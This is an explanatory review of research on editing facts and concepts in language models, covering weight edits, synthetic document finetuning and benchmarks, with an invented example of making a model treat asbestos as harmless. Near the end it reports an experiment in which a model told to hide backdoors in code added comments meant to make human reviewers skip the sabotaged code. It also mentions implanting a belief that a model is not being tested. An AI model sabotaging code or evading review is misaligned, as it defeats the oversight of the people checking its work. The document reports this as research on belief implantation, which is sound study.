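# Editing a concept inside a language model: does the change reach the model's reasoning?

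## What it means to edit a concept rather than a fact

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into short units called tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the model's weights, billions of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The prompt is the text that a user or operator supplies. The model uses its weights and the prompt to compute an internal state, which is a long list of numbers for each token in each layer of the network. This state lasts only as long as the computation.

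Anything a model can report without help from the prompt, such as that bananas are fruits, comes from its weights. These associations formed while training adjusted the weights to predict text, so there is no entry that an engineer can look up and correct. Knowledge editing, or model editing, is the field of research that tries to change what a model treats as true without retraining it from scratch. Much of this work aims to repair errors and outdated facts, but safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a model that believes, during a safety test, that nobody is testing it. The paper uses "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if the claim were true.

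### Four places to make the change

The most targeted approach overwrites weights directly. Researchers call it locate-then-edit because it starts by finding the weights that seem to store an association. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) describes the best-known method, ROME, as a rank-one modification of the weights in a few chosen modules. This means adding to a table of weights the product of one column of numbers and one row, which is about the simplest change such a table allows. A later method, MEMIT, works on the internal state that the subject of a sentence produces in the middle layers. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), MEMIT alters the weights so that this state leads to a new vector, chosen so that the model gives the new answer.

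In retraining, or finetuning, the researcher continues training the model on supplied text, and the training process determines the weight changes. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses a large set of machine-written documents that all treat one claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. They had a language model write papers, news articles and textbook passages set in that world, then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a masked tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

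An activation intervention changes the internal state while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. REMEDI, the method of Hernandez and colleagues, computes a replacement for the state of a single token at a single layer:

z = h_entity + W·h_attr + b

Here h_entity is the model's state for a name such as "John", h_attr is its state for a phrase such as "plays the oboe", and W and b are numbers that REMEDI learns from examples. Replacing h_entity with z makes the model more likely to continue "John went to work at" with "the concert hall".

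The last place to make an edit is the prompt. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines in-context editing as a change made with frozen weights, in which a retriever picks demonstrations from a pool and adds them to the base prompt. The crudest version is one line at the top of the prompt: "Assume that the following is true". Models often go along with such a line, but Sutradhar and Roger found that the small open model they studied almost always named the prompt as its source when it did so. People do not cite a source in this way for things they simply believe. To address this, Sutradhar and Roger combined prompting with finetuning. They finetuned one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a tag, so that it would later treat a new fact in the same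 tag as its own knowledge.

### Fact edits

Most of the field edits facts of a very plain shape. A fact is a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. A fact edit keeps the subject and the relation and swaps the object:

(subject, relation, object) → (subject, relation, new object)

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the footballer Lionel Messi as an example. The subject is Messi, the relation is "team", and the edit replaces Paris Saint-Germain with Inter Miami.

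Researchers usually test such an edit for efficacy, generalisation and specificity, which *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines in the usual way. Efficacy means that the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalisation means that it gives the same answer to a paraphrase of that question. Specificity, which many papers call locality, means that its answers on unrelated subjects stay the same. The 2026 work on in-context editing uses "generality" more broadly, to include every question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact, which is a far harder requirement. Under the narrower definition, a high generalisation score shows only that the model gives the new answer when the question is paraphrased.

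Dependent questions matter because changing one fact can change others. If Messi changes teams, he probably changes leagues, and perhaps his country of residence. Cohen and colleagues call these implied changes the ripple effect of the edit, and they call the number of affected facts its severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also moves the Colosseum and may change the local language. Adding a sibling to the musician Prince affects far fewer facts. Because the implied changes can be numerous, the researchers' benchmark checks only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. The limit is a practical one, since someone with a complete enough database of triples could follow the links and list most of what ought to change.

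### Concept edits

A concept edit changes what a general term means or implies. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, write a concept as a pair, C = (c, d), where c is the name and d the definition. The edit keeps the name and replaces the definition:

C = (c, d) → C* = (c, d*)

In their example, the concept c is "publisher" and its definition d is a company that prints and distributes pressed goods or electronic media. Individual publishers, such as Victoria University Press, are instances of the concept. Changing the definition may exclude some instances and admit others. *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of "gender". The old definition is a binary classification based on biological sex, so the instances are male and female and the concept belongs to the category of biology. The new definition describes a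 personal identity that also involves psychology. Non-binary then becomes an instance, and the answer to "does gender belong to the category of psychology?" changes, although the edit states neither of these changes.

In both benchmarks, each edit gives one concept the definition of another. For example, an edit in ConceptEdit, the test set of Wang and colleagues, may give some other concept the definition of a skyscraper, "very tall building". The correct answers are then known, because instances of the borrowed definition are already recorded. But the edits are odd, because people revising a concept mostly keep the definition and change one thing that follows from it.

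An edit to a concept can have the same grammatical form as an edit to a fact. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and for the weight-overwriting method in their comparison, they wrote this as an ordinary swap of one grammatical object for another. But "cake" is a general term, so the change bears on the code for a smart oven, safety rules in commercial kitchens and what bakeries spend to maintain their equipment. Slocum and colleagues asked their models about all of these. An edit is conceptual when nobody can list all its consequences in advance.

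Part of the difficulty is that a general term applies to many cases that no database holds, including cases that do not exist yet, and what follows in each case depends on what else is true. A database of triples records that a given building stands in a given city, but not what a plumber should do on finding a certain material behind a certain wall.

An edit may also leave its consequences unclear. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The claim alone is not enough to determine whether the length of the year changes or some other mechanism preserves it. This is one reason they train on a description of a whole world.

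Ye and colleagues make a related point mathematically. Training on an edit means fitting a target distribution p, which contains the edited sentence and nothing about any more complicated question z, so p(z) = 0. The training loss measures the gap between p and the model's own distribution, and it reaches zero when the model reproduces the edited sentence. Many different models do that, and they can give opposite answers to z. What Ye and colleagues call inductive biases determine which of these models the training produces. These biases are the model's state before the edit, the layers the method may change, and the details of the optimisation. The argument also applies to fact edits, but an evaluator can usually look up what the right answer to z would be after a fact edit, and may have to argue for one after a concept edit.

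### An illustration: asbestos as a harmless fibre

Suppose someone edits a model to treat asbestos as harmless. The example is invented, and its answers are what one would expect in principle, not results. The name c is "asbestos". The old definition d is "a fibrous mineral whose dust causes cancer and lung disease when inhaled". The new definition d* is "a fibrous mineral that is harmless when inhaled". The training sentence is "Asbestos is a harmless fibre."

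The table lists seven questions, roughly in order of their distance from that sentence, with the control last. One column gives the answers of a model that has only memorised the sentence, and another gives those of a model in which the concept has changed.

| Test | Question | Before the edit | Memorised sentence | Changed concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained sentence | Asbestos is a … fibre | hazardous | harmless | harmless |
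| Paraphrase | Would you call asbestos dangerous or harmless? | dangerous | harmless, if the wording is close enough | harmless |
| Reversed question | Do the harmless fibres include asbestos? | no | no | yes |
| Category | Is asbestos a carcinogen? | yes | yes | no |
| Consequence | Does a renovator drilling into asbestos board need a respirator? | yes | yes | not because of the asbestos |
| Decision | Plan and price the removal of old asbestos pipe insulation | sealed work area, specialist crew | sealed work area, specialist crew | ordinary crew, no special precautions against the fibre |
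| Unrelated control | Is it safe to run a car engine in a closed garage? | no | no | no |

The usual tests of efficacy, generalisation (in the narrow sense) and specificity correspond to the rows for the trained sentence, the paraphrase and the control. The two edited models agree on those rows and differ only on the four in between. A model that has memorised a sentence can therefore pass all three tests while still relying on the older knowledge in everything else it does, which is known as surface compliance.

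Ordering the questions by distance has some empirical support. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models finetuned on liberal or conservative conversations and tested on direct political questions, broader questions of worldview and a task that measures gender bias. The ideological shift was smaller on questions further in meaning from the training material, though it still affected behaviour on the gender bias task. A real edit may well therefore change the answers to only the nearer questions in the table.

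Some answers in the last column are less certain than they look. Drilling into board raises other dust, so a careful model might still recommend a respirator, and a grader who accepted only "no" would mark that answer wrong. The answer about the decision is even less certain, because many countries regulate asbestos removal by law and the edit did not cover those laws. A model with a thoroughly changed concept could conclude either that the rules rest on a mistake but the contractor must still follow them, or that no such rules exist, and neither answer would be an error.

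An edited model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Ye and colleagues point out that MEMIT's way of editing is consistent with two rules: "change this one relation of the subject" and "whenever the subject appears, produce the new object". When they asked MEMIT-edited models about a different relation of the same subject, the models rated the edited object above the correct answer in 70 to 75 per cent of cases. A model edited this way might answer "no respirator" for asbestos only because "harmless" now follows the word "asbestos" everywhere. Asking what asbestos is made of would reveal this, so the controls should include that question alongside the garage one.

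### The reversed question and the reversal curse

Language models can have trouble with reversed questions even about facts learned in ordinary training. In this failure, called the reversal curse, a model that has learned "A is B" does not answer with A when a question supplies B. For example, a model may learn that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, yet when asked who the first woman in space was, give her name no higher a probability than a random name.

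Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* with invented celebrities. They finetuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest model could name the person from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in this reverse direction, and adding examples of other facts stated in both orders didn't help. When the fact was in the prompt, the models could answer in both directions.

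Edited models have the same problem with reversed facts. Xu, Ma and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, edited the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with AlphaEdit, a recent locate-then-edit method. The model recalled 98.45 per cent of the edited facts in the direction of the edit and 0.88 per cent in reverse. With an in-context method, the same model recalled 51.78 per cent in reverse.

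The reversed question about asbestos needs careful wording. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of "A is B" does not always give a valid inverse. Even if asbestos were a harmless fibre, "a harmless fibre is asbestos" would be false of cotton. Xu and colleagues had the same problem when many subjects shared one object, so they asked yes-or-no questions, as in the table. Guessing gets half of such questions right, so a single correct answer is weak evidence.

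The reversed question is a limited test of an edit, whether the model passes or fails. Language models often know a fact in only one direction. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity in only 33 per cent of those pairs. Failing the reversed question therefore does not show that an edit is shallower than the model's other knowledge. Passing it does not show that the edit changed a single concept, because a model can learn the two directions separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models given standard training scored near zero on reversals, while training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to fill in hidden words raised its score on the celebrity test to 45 per cent. When the training never hid the source of the fact (the A in "A is B"), the score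 fell back to zero. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were also far apart, as though they had been stored separately, although the probes could detect only linear relations and may have missed a subtler link.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about which column of the asbestos table real edits produce, and about where to intervene to produce the last column. Wang and colleagues, and later Niu and colleagues, support the view that existing edits change the definition but not the concept, since their edited models recite the new wording but mostly sort examples as before. Slocum and colleagues argue that broad, consistent training can change the concept. They judge this by belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim generalises, withstands challenge and resembles ordinary knowledge inside the model. A third view is that an edit spreads when the model combines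 it with other knowledge by reasoning at answer time. This view draws on the success of prompting in the tests of Cohen and colleagues and on newer experiments by Ye and colleagues. A fourth view, for which Hernandez and colleagues provide the early evidence, is that edits should change the internal representation, because what the model writes next depends on that state whether the information came from training or from the prompt.

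## The view that edits change the definition and not the concept

Most of the evidence for this view comes from edits made directly to the weights. The way these edits work gives a reason to expect that a concept's examples won't follow its new definition. This reason is clearest in ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method that researchers have used in all the main experiments on concept edits.

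### What ROME does to the weights

Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward block has two tables of weights. The first turns the token's internal state into a long vector called the key. The second, W, multiplies the key to give another vector, the value, which the model adds back into the state. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, set out the usual assumption behind this kind of editing, which is that W stores knowledge as pairs of keys and values:

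W·kᵢ = vᵢ

The key acts as a label for the subject, and the value carries what the model associates with that subject. To change an association, an editor changes the value for that key.

One edit in the ConceptEdit benchmark gives the concept "military person" the definition of a jockey. The prompt is "The definition of military person is", and the target continuation is "someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing". ROME runs the prompt through the model and records the key, k*, at the last token of the subject, here "person". To find a new value, v*, it freezes all the weights and gradually adjusts the block's output at that token until the jockey definition becomes a likely continuation. It then changes W so that k* produces v*.

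Many changes to W would achieve this. ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the values of other keys, sampled from ordinary text such as Wikipedia. In symbols, it minimises the total squared change in W·k over the sampled keys, subject to W′·k* = v*. The solution is:

W′ = W + (v* − W·k*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is the sum of k·kᵀ over the sampled keys, so it reflects the directions in which ordinary keys tend to point. The term v* − W·k* is the difference between the desired value and the value the old weights produced. Multiplying this column vector by the row vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ gives the rank-one change.

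Putting a different key k through the new weights shows what the edit does to any other question:

W′·k = W·k + s(k)·(v* − W·k*), where s(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

The edit adds the same vector for every key k, scaled by a strength s(k). This strength is 1 for the edited key and close to 0 for most keys that are very different from it.

If "military person" really meant jockey, Earle Wheeler, an American general, would no longer count as one. A question about him that contains the words "military person" will trigger the edit to some degree, but the added vector was chosen to produce words about horse racing, not the answer "no". A question about him without those words will hardly trigger the edit. The asbestos edit would have the same weakness, because a renovator might ask about old lagging on the pipes of a 1950s boiler room without using the word "asbestos".

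The objective even works against the edit's consequences, because it sets one condition, on one sentence, and penalizes every other change, including changes to what the model already associates with generals.

The concept might still change, because later layers process v*. If v* happened to be close to the value that "jockey" normally produces, the model might also apply much of what it knows about jockeys. But the objective doesn't favor such a v* over one that only triggers the right words, so testing is needed to find out whether anything else changes.

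### Old examples stay where they were

Wang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this in 2024. They started from DBpedia, a database that arranges things in a tree of classes, and kept 452 classes that had recorded members. They took a one-line definition of each class from Wikidata and checked it by hand. They then prepared two edits to each definition. One replaced it with a definition from the same top-level group, as with the military person and the jockey. The other used a definition from a different group, so that a military person became a "place of any size, in which people live".

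They tested the edits on four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and restored the model after each edit. They used two locate-then-edit methods, ROME and MEMIT. The other two methods were finetuning a single feed-forward layer and stating the new definition in a prompt.

To see whether the concept had moved, Wang and colleagues devised a measure called Instance Change. They first ask the model whether some example t belongs to the concept C, and ask again after the edit:

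Instance Change = I(t ∈ C) before − I(t ∈ C*) after

I is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The new definition always belongs to something else, so the right answer after the edit is "no". A perfect edit would average 100 per cent.

The highest Instance Change score for any model and method was 35.62 per cent, for MEMIT on Llama 2. The same edits scored 90.92 per cent on reliability, which measures how accurately the model predicts the words of the new definition. On Mistral, ROME scored over 96 per cent on reliability and about 11 per cent on Instance Change.

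Finetuning taught the new definitions best, but in the same-group edits it had almost no effect on how the models sorted examples. It reached 100 per cent reliability on both Llama 2 and Mistral. When Llama 2 wrote its definitions freely and GPT-4 judged them, finetuning again did best, with 366 definitions closer to the new wording and 71 closer to the old. Yet its Instance Change for the same-group edits was 0.66 per cent on Llama 2, or three concepts out of 452, and zero on Mistral.

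Wang and colleagues used causal tracing to look for an explanation. This technique adds noise to the model's state for chosen words, then restores the clean state one place at a time to see where that recovers the answer. For the concept "publisher", the model's answers to questions linking an example to its category depended heavily on attention in the early layers. ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward weights, so Wang and colleagues suggest that these methods may leave that link unchanged. Their evidence comes from a small number of concepts.

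These results are from 2024, on models that were small even then. Instance Change is also flawed because it gives credit for any "no", including one from a model that has become confused about the category. Niu and colleagues improved on this in 2025 with RelEdit, which covers the same number of concepts but also tests examples that the new definition should bring in. One of their edits gives "island" the definition "athlete who plays American football". The edited model should then stop classifying Saba as an island and start classifying the player Adam Bisnowaty as one. They call the score on questions about new examples, such as Bisnowaty, portability.

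The two scores are easier to interpret together, because a model that answers "yes" to everything gets 0 on Instance Change and 100 on portability. Subtracting Instance Change from 100 gives the share of old examples that the edited model still accepts. The table compares this with the share of new examples the model accepts, in per cent, for the same-group edits. MICE is Niu and colleagues' own prompting method.

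| Model | Method | Reliability on the new definition | Still accepts an old example | Accepts a new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 99.7 | 59.3 | 19.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 96.9 | 65.9 | 25.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Prompt | 89.4 | 93.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | MICE | 92.3 | 81.7 | 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 96.5 | 89.4 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 95.4 | 83.4 | 65.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompt | 90.2 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
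| Mistral 7B | MICE | 93.1 | 93.8 | 95.5 |

If the concept had changed, the values in the last column would be high and those in the column before it would be low. Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern after a ROME edit, and is three times as likely to accept an old example as a new one. Mistral answers "yes" to most questions, so its high portability scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

The pattern holds beyond these rows. Niu and colleagues tested four weight-editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, single-layer finetuning, and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes) on four models, with both same-group and cross-group edits. The edited model accepted new examples more often than old ones in only two of these 32 combinations, both on the smallest model and by less than three percentage points.

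These measures may not carry over to realistic edits. Niu and colleagues' new definition of gender, for instance, adds "non-binary" but keeps "male" and "female", so a model that had learned it perfectly would score zero on Instance Change. The measure is valid for the benchmark only because each edit there replaces the whole definition.

### Properties and parent categories

A concept also connects a thing to its properties. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a kind of dog will expect it to bark. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests whether edited models make the same kind of inference. Each edit moves an item from one category to another, for instance by reclassifying a cobra as a kind of dog, and the model then answers multiple-choice questions about the item's properties. The benchmark has 976 edits and about 9,000 questions, all about everyday things such as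 animals, foods and vehicles.

Strictly speaking, these are fact edits, since "dog" keeps its meaning and only the cobra's membership in the category changes. But the consequences of the edit depend on the concept, and the model wasn't trained on them. The right answers are also fairly clear, which isn't always true of benchmarks built from counterfactual facts.

Powell and colleagues separated the properties that the old and new categories share from those that only the new one has. They call the score on the shared properties "invariance" and the score on the others "consistency". They tested Llama 2 7B, and random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

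| | Edit succeeded | Invariance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3% | 78% | 14% |
| Finetuning | 98% | 73% | 23% |
| ROME | 78% | 76% | 43% |
| Prompt | 100% | 91% | 47% |
| People | – | 91% | 86% |

The unedited model scores below chance on consistency because the item's old property is usually among the wrong options, and the model picks it. Finetuning taught the model the new category almost perfectly, but the model still scored near chance on what follows from it. ROME did better, scoring roughly three tenths of the way from chance to the human score, so a weight edit can affect more than the sentence it targets. Powell and colleagues take the result as a sign that consistent editing is possible in principle.

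It is less clear how much understanding this reflects. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank "barks" above a few alternatives. An edit that pushes the model towards "dog" whenever "cobra" appears may make "barks" more likely simply because the word is associated with "dog". Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that MEMIT-edited models favoured the new object when asked about a different relation.

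After ROME edits, consistency was slightly lower for typical items such as the Labrador (40 per cent) than for atypical ones such as the Pekingese (45 per cent). The typical items appear about ten times as often in a large body of training text. One would expect this result if older knowledge competes with the edit, though the difference is small.

Niu and colleagues also tested parent categories, as with gender and psychology. They asked whether the edited concept belongs to the parent category of the concept whose definition it borrowed, and whether the two concepts now share a parent.

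Only the cross-group edits test this. In a same-group edit, such as replacing the definition of "military person" with that of "jockey", both definitions fall under the same parent, so a model that ignored the edit would still answer the parent question correctly. Niu and colleagues report that Mistral's average score on that question fell from 91 per cent for same-group edits to 78 per cent for cross-group ones. They suggest that related concepts lie close together inside the model, so updates spread easily between them. A simpler explanation is that same-group edits don't change the correct answer.

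On the cross-group edits, Llama 2 placed the concept under its new parent in 49 per cent of cases after ROME, 52 per cent after MEMIT and 79 per cent with the definition in the prompt. The gap was wider on the question about a shared parent, where the figures were 32, 30 and 93 per cent. Mistral did better than Llama 2 after ROME, with 90 per cent on the first question and 65 per cent on the second.

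The correct answer to all of these questions is "yes", so a model that tends to answer "yes" will score well. Niu and colleagues also did not ask about the old parent, such as whether an island is still a place. A model could therefore score well by adding the new parent without dropping the old one.

### The new definition in reverse

Xu and colleagues extended their work on the reversal curse to concepts in a version of the study that includes a Qwen-3 model from 2025. They turned 902 edits from ConceptEdit into yes-or-no questions about the reversed statement. In the military example, the question would be whether someone who rides horses in races is a military person.

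After a ROME edit, Llama 3 8B reproduced the new definition in 98 per cent of cases but accepted the reversed statement in 37 per cent. RECT, a later locate-then-edit method, had the best reverse score of any combination in the test, at 41 per cent, while finetuning scored 11 per cent.

Xu and colleagues conclude that edited models learn to reproduce the new description without learning that it excludes the old one. The scores support the first claim better than the second, because a low score means that the model does not apply the new definition in reverse, possibly for reasons unrelated to the old meaning. RelEdit provides better evidence that the old meaning survives, since ROME-edited models still accepted most of the old examples.

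They also attribute the failure to models storing concepts in an abstract and distributed way. Their own results on facts make this doubtful. On yes-or-no questions about reversed facts, Llama 3 scored 45 per cent after ROME, 35 after MEMIT and 41 after RECT. The corresponding scores for concepts were 37, 34 and 41. Only ROME scored noticeably lower on concepts, so concept edits made with these methods seem to fail on reversed questions in much the same way as fact edits.

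### Writing in the consequences one by one

If editing the definition doesn't also change its consequences, an engineer might edit those separately. Asbestos would need one edit for the claim that it doesn't cause cancer, another for the claim that drilling into it requires no respirator, another for the removal of pipe insulation, and so on. But nobody can list every consequence, and there is a limit to how many edits the weights can take.

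Ma and colleagues measured this by making one edit after another to the same model without restoring it. They trace the damage to what mathematicians call the condition number of W:

κ = σ_max / σ_min

The two quantities on the right are the largest and smallest factors by which W stretches a vector. Ma and colleagues proved that a larger κ weakens the guarantee that an edit leaves the other key-value pairs intact. They found that κ rises quickly as edits accumulate, so the 201st edit can do much more harm than the first.

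Llama 2 got worse after fewer concept edits than fact edits. When ROME was used to edit facts, the model still performed fairly well through about 50 edits but declined noticeably after 100. The table gives the figures for concept edits, also made with ROME on Llama 2.

| Concept edits made | New definition recalled | Unrelated answers kept | Instance Change | Score on reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
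| 20 | 49% | 36% | 25% | 75 |
| 50 | 55% | 20% | 12% | 21 |
| 100 | 28% | 6% | 10% | 12 |
| 200 | 10% | 5% | −9% | 0 |

Ma and colleagues interpret the low Instance Change as a sign that ROME changes a concept's definition but not the concept's relation to its examples. Only the top row is of much use in testing this. After 100 edits the model has lost most of its abilities, so its answers about categories are little evidence about any concept. Even after 20 edits it recalled only half of the new definitions, and the sample is small, since a quarter of 20 concepts is only five.

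The faster damage is more informative, but its cause is uncertain because the experiment can't separate the effect of abstractness from that of length. Ma and colleagues attribute it to concepts being more abstract than facts. But the definitions in ConceptEdit are also longer, averaging about 13 tokens, while most answers in ZsRE, a standard set of fact edits, have fewer than ten. ROME has to find a single vector that makes the model produce the whole string, and a longer string may require a larger change to the weights.

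Their remedy, PRUNE, shrinks the largest components of the accumulated change before adding it to W. After 200 concept edits with PRUNE, the model scored 73 on the reasoning test instead of 0 and recalled 36 per cent of the definitions instead of 10. Instance Change rose to 32 per cent, about what Wang and colleagues got from a single ROME edit on the chat version of the same model. So PRUNE protects the model from damage but does not make the examples follow the definition.

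Niu and colleagues tried adding consequences in the same batch as the definition. They had a language model name examples of the borrowed concept, then used MEMIT to write three or five extra edits into Llama 2. Scores for old and new examples rose, especially for cross-group edits, but scores on shared parents, which the extra edits didn't mention, fell slightly. It seems more likely that the model learned a few more sentences than that it revised the concept.

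MICE, the remedy they propose, leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps every edited definition in a separate memory. When a question arrives, the model identifies the concepts in it and drafts a definition of each. If the memory holds a definition that contradicts a draft, the stored definition replaces it. The model then answers with the corrected definitions in context. When asked whether gender belongs to psychology, for example, it would have the new definition of gender and its own definition of psychology in context.

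With MICE, the models accepted new examples much more often than with ROME, by 26 percentage points on Llama 2 for same-group edits. But they also kept more of the old examples, and MICE scored below ROME on Instance Change for all four models. Even with the new definition in its prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model can still classify Saba as an island. This counts against a simple version of the view, in which the problem lies entirely in writing to the weights.

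### Small models, single sentences and strange swaps

All these experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies now deploy. TAXI gives some support to the objection that a larger model would do better. Llama 2 reached only 47 per cent consistency when the prompt told it to imagine the new category, barely ahead of the 43 per cent it reached when edited with ROME. People given the same instruction reached 86 per cent. Most of the gap between ROME and people therefore reflects how well this model can reason from a premise, whether the premise comes from an edit or a prompt.

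Results on model size are mixed. When Niu and colleagues applied ROME to three versions of Qwen2, the score on shared parents rose from 7 per cent on the smallest, with half a billion parameters, to 61 per cent on the largest, with 7 billion. Over the same range, Instance Change for same-group edits fell from 30 to 19 per cent. In the reversal test of Xu and colleagues, ROME scored 19 per cent on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 35 on Llama 2 7B, but only 38 on the 13-billion version. With the new definition in the prompt, Instance Change for same-group edits rose only from 7 to 8 per cent between the 7- and 13-billion versions of Llama 2, but from 5 to 34 per cent between versions of the same sizes of Baichuan2, another open model. Niu and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to do better on questions about examples. However, the larger Baichuan2 also accepted far fewer new examples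 (31 per cent instead of 73), so it may simply have answered "no" more often.

ROME's objective rewards one sentence and penalises everything else, whatever the model's size. Size could help only if a larger model's later layers made better use of v*. How a model stores relations may matter more than its size. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that edits reached reversed and dependent facts in models whose internal representations had a bilinear structure.

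Another complaint is that the benchmark edits are too odd to be a fair test. A name such as "military person" makes its old meaning obvious, so a sensible reader might keep that meaning and treat the new definition as a mistake. If oddness were the main problem, the milder same-group swaps should have changed more examples than the cross-group ones. For ROME on Llama 2, Wang and colleagues found that same-group swaps changed 33 per cent of examples and cross-group swaps changed 35 per cent. But both kinds of swap replace the whole definition. The asbestos edit would change one clause and keep nearly all of the old definition, and these benchmarks contain nothing like it.

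The objection that the edits are only one sentence long is harder to answer. Every edit in ConceptEdit and RelEdit gives a new definition without explaining why it changed or what else is true as a result. A person who read only that might well memorise it and carry on as before. The finetuning in these studies also adjusted only a single layer, using the same short statement. Its near-zero Instance Change therefore doesn't show that finetuning on thousands of varied documents would also fail, since those documents would give the model many examples of people reasoning and acting on the new meaning.

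## The view that broad, consistent training can change the concept

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) supplies documents of that kind. The idea is that a model will change what it associates with a subject if it is trained on enough varied text written as if the new version were true. For asbestos, the text might include building surveys that pass old insulation without comment, price quotes from ordinary removal crews, and textbooks that list the fibre beside cotton and wool. The model will predict this text better if it drops the old idea that asbestos is hazardous.

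### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described the pipeline that Slocum and colleagues later adapted. Rowan Wang, who led this work at the AI company Anthropic, is not the Wang behind ConceptEdit. The researchers begin with two universe contexts, one for the false claim and one for the real world, which they keep for testing. The rest goes as follows:

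1. A language model reduces the false universe context to a list of key facts.
2. For each key fact, it brainstorms types of document that might mention the fact, and turns each type into several specific plans.
3. It writes several documents for each plan, with the whole universe context in its prompt.
4. It criticises and rewrites each document, taking out leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]" and any statement of the real fact.
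5. The researchers train the target model on the finished documents as if they were ordinary web text.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues originally reported that the rewriting step greatly strengthened belief. In a June 2025 correction, they explained that a bug had left the universe context out of the prompt for the first drafts. The drafts therefore sometimes contradicted that context, and rewriting had been removing the contradictions. After they fixed the bug, rewriting still helped, but less.

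The documents average about 500 tokens, so a set of 40,000 comes to some 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating one set at about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Training then minimises the usual loss for predicting text:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum covers every token in the document except the tag at its start. This objective covers thousands of passages, many of them about people acting on the claim, whereas ROME's had a single target sentence. Ye and colleagues argue that one edited sentence leaves complicated questions open. The passages are likely to address many of these questions and so favour particular answers.

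The weights need not change in a complicated way. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning that leaves a table of weights W in place and learns two narrow tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

The researchers normally limited BA, LoRA's change to a weight matrix, to rank 64. When they limited it to rank one, as in ROME, the implanted belief was much weaker after one pass through the documents but strong after ten. The comparison isn't exact, because LoRA usually changes many matrices at once and ROME changes only one. But the result suggests that ROME's trouble with the consequences of an edit comes more from its objective than from the low rank of its change.

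### Claims that took hold and claims that didn't

Wang, Griffin and colleagues worked mainly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and chose twelve false claims at three levels of plausibility. Four concerned events after the model's training data ended, for instance that President Trump had announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway (the real one was Stargate, at $500 billion). Four contradicted events that the training data covered, for instance that Saudi Arabia was one of twelve nations bidding for the 2034 World Cup, when it was the only bidder. The last four, which they called egregiously false, were that cakes bake best at 450°F with frozen butter in the batter, that gravity follows an inverse cube law, that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024, and that the results of mathematical expressions depend on a person's location.

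At all three levels, the finetuned models tended to give the false version in answer to both multiple-choice and open questions. The strictest test put the true and false universe contexts in the prompt and asked the model to reason about which was more likely to be true. The models chose the false context steadily less often as the claims became less plausible, and they mostly rejected the most egregious claims. For example, Haiku would use a false inverse cube law of gravity to solve a physics problem, but recognise that the law was wrong when it saw both contexts together.

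Another experiment separated using a claim from endorsing it even more sharply. The researchers told a model in its system prompt to hide backdoors in the code it wrote. They had also implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip any code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments to its sabotaged code, although it scored near zero on the strict test for the same claim. It acted on something that it would have called false if asked to think about it. (Putting the claim in the prompt worked too, so this particular trick didn't need SDF.)

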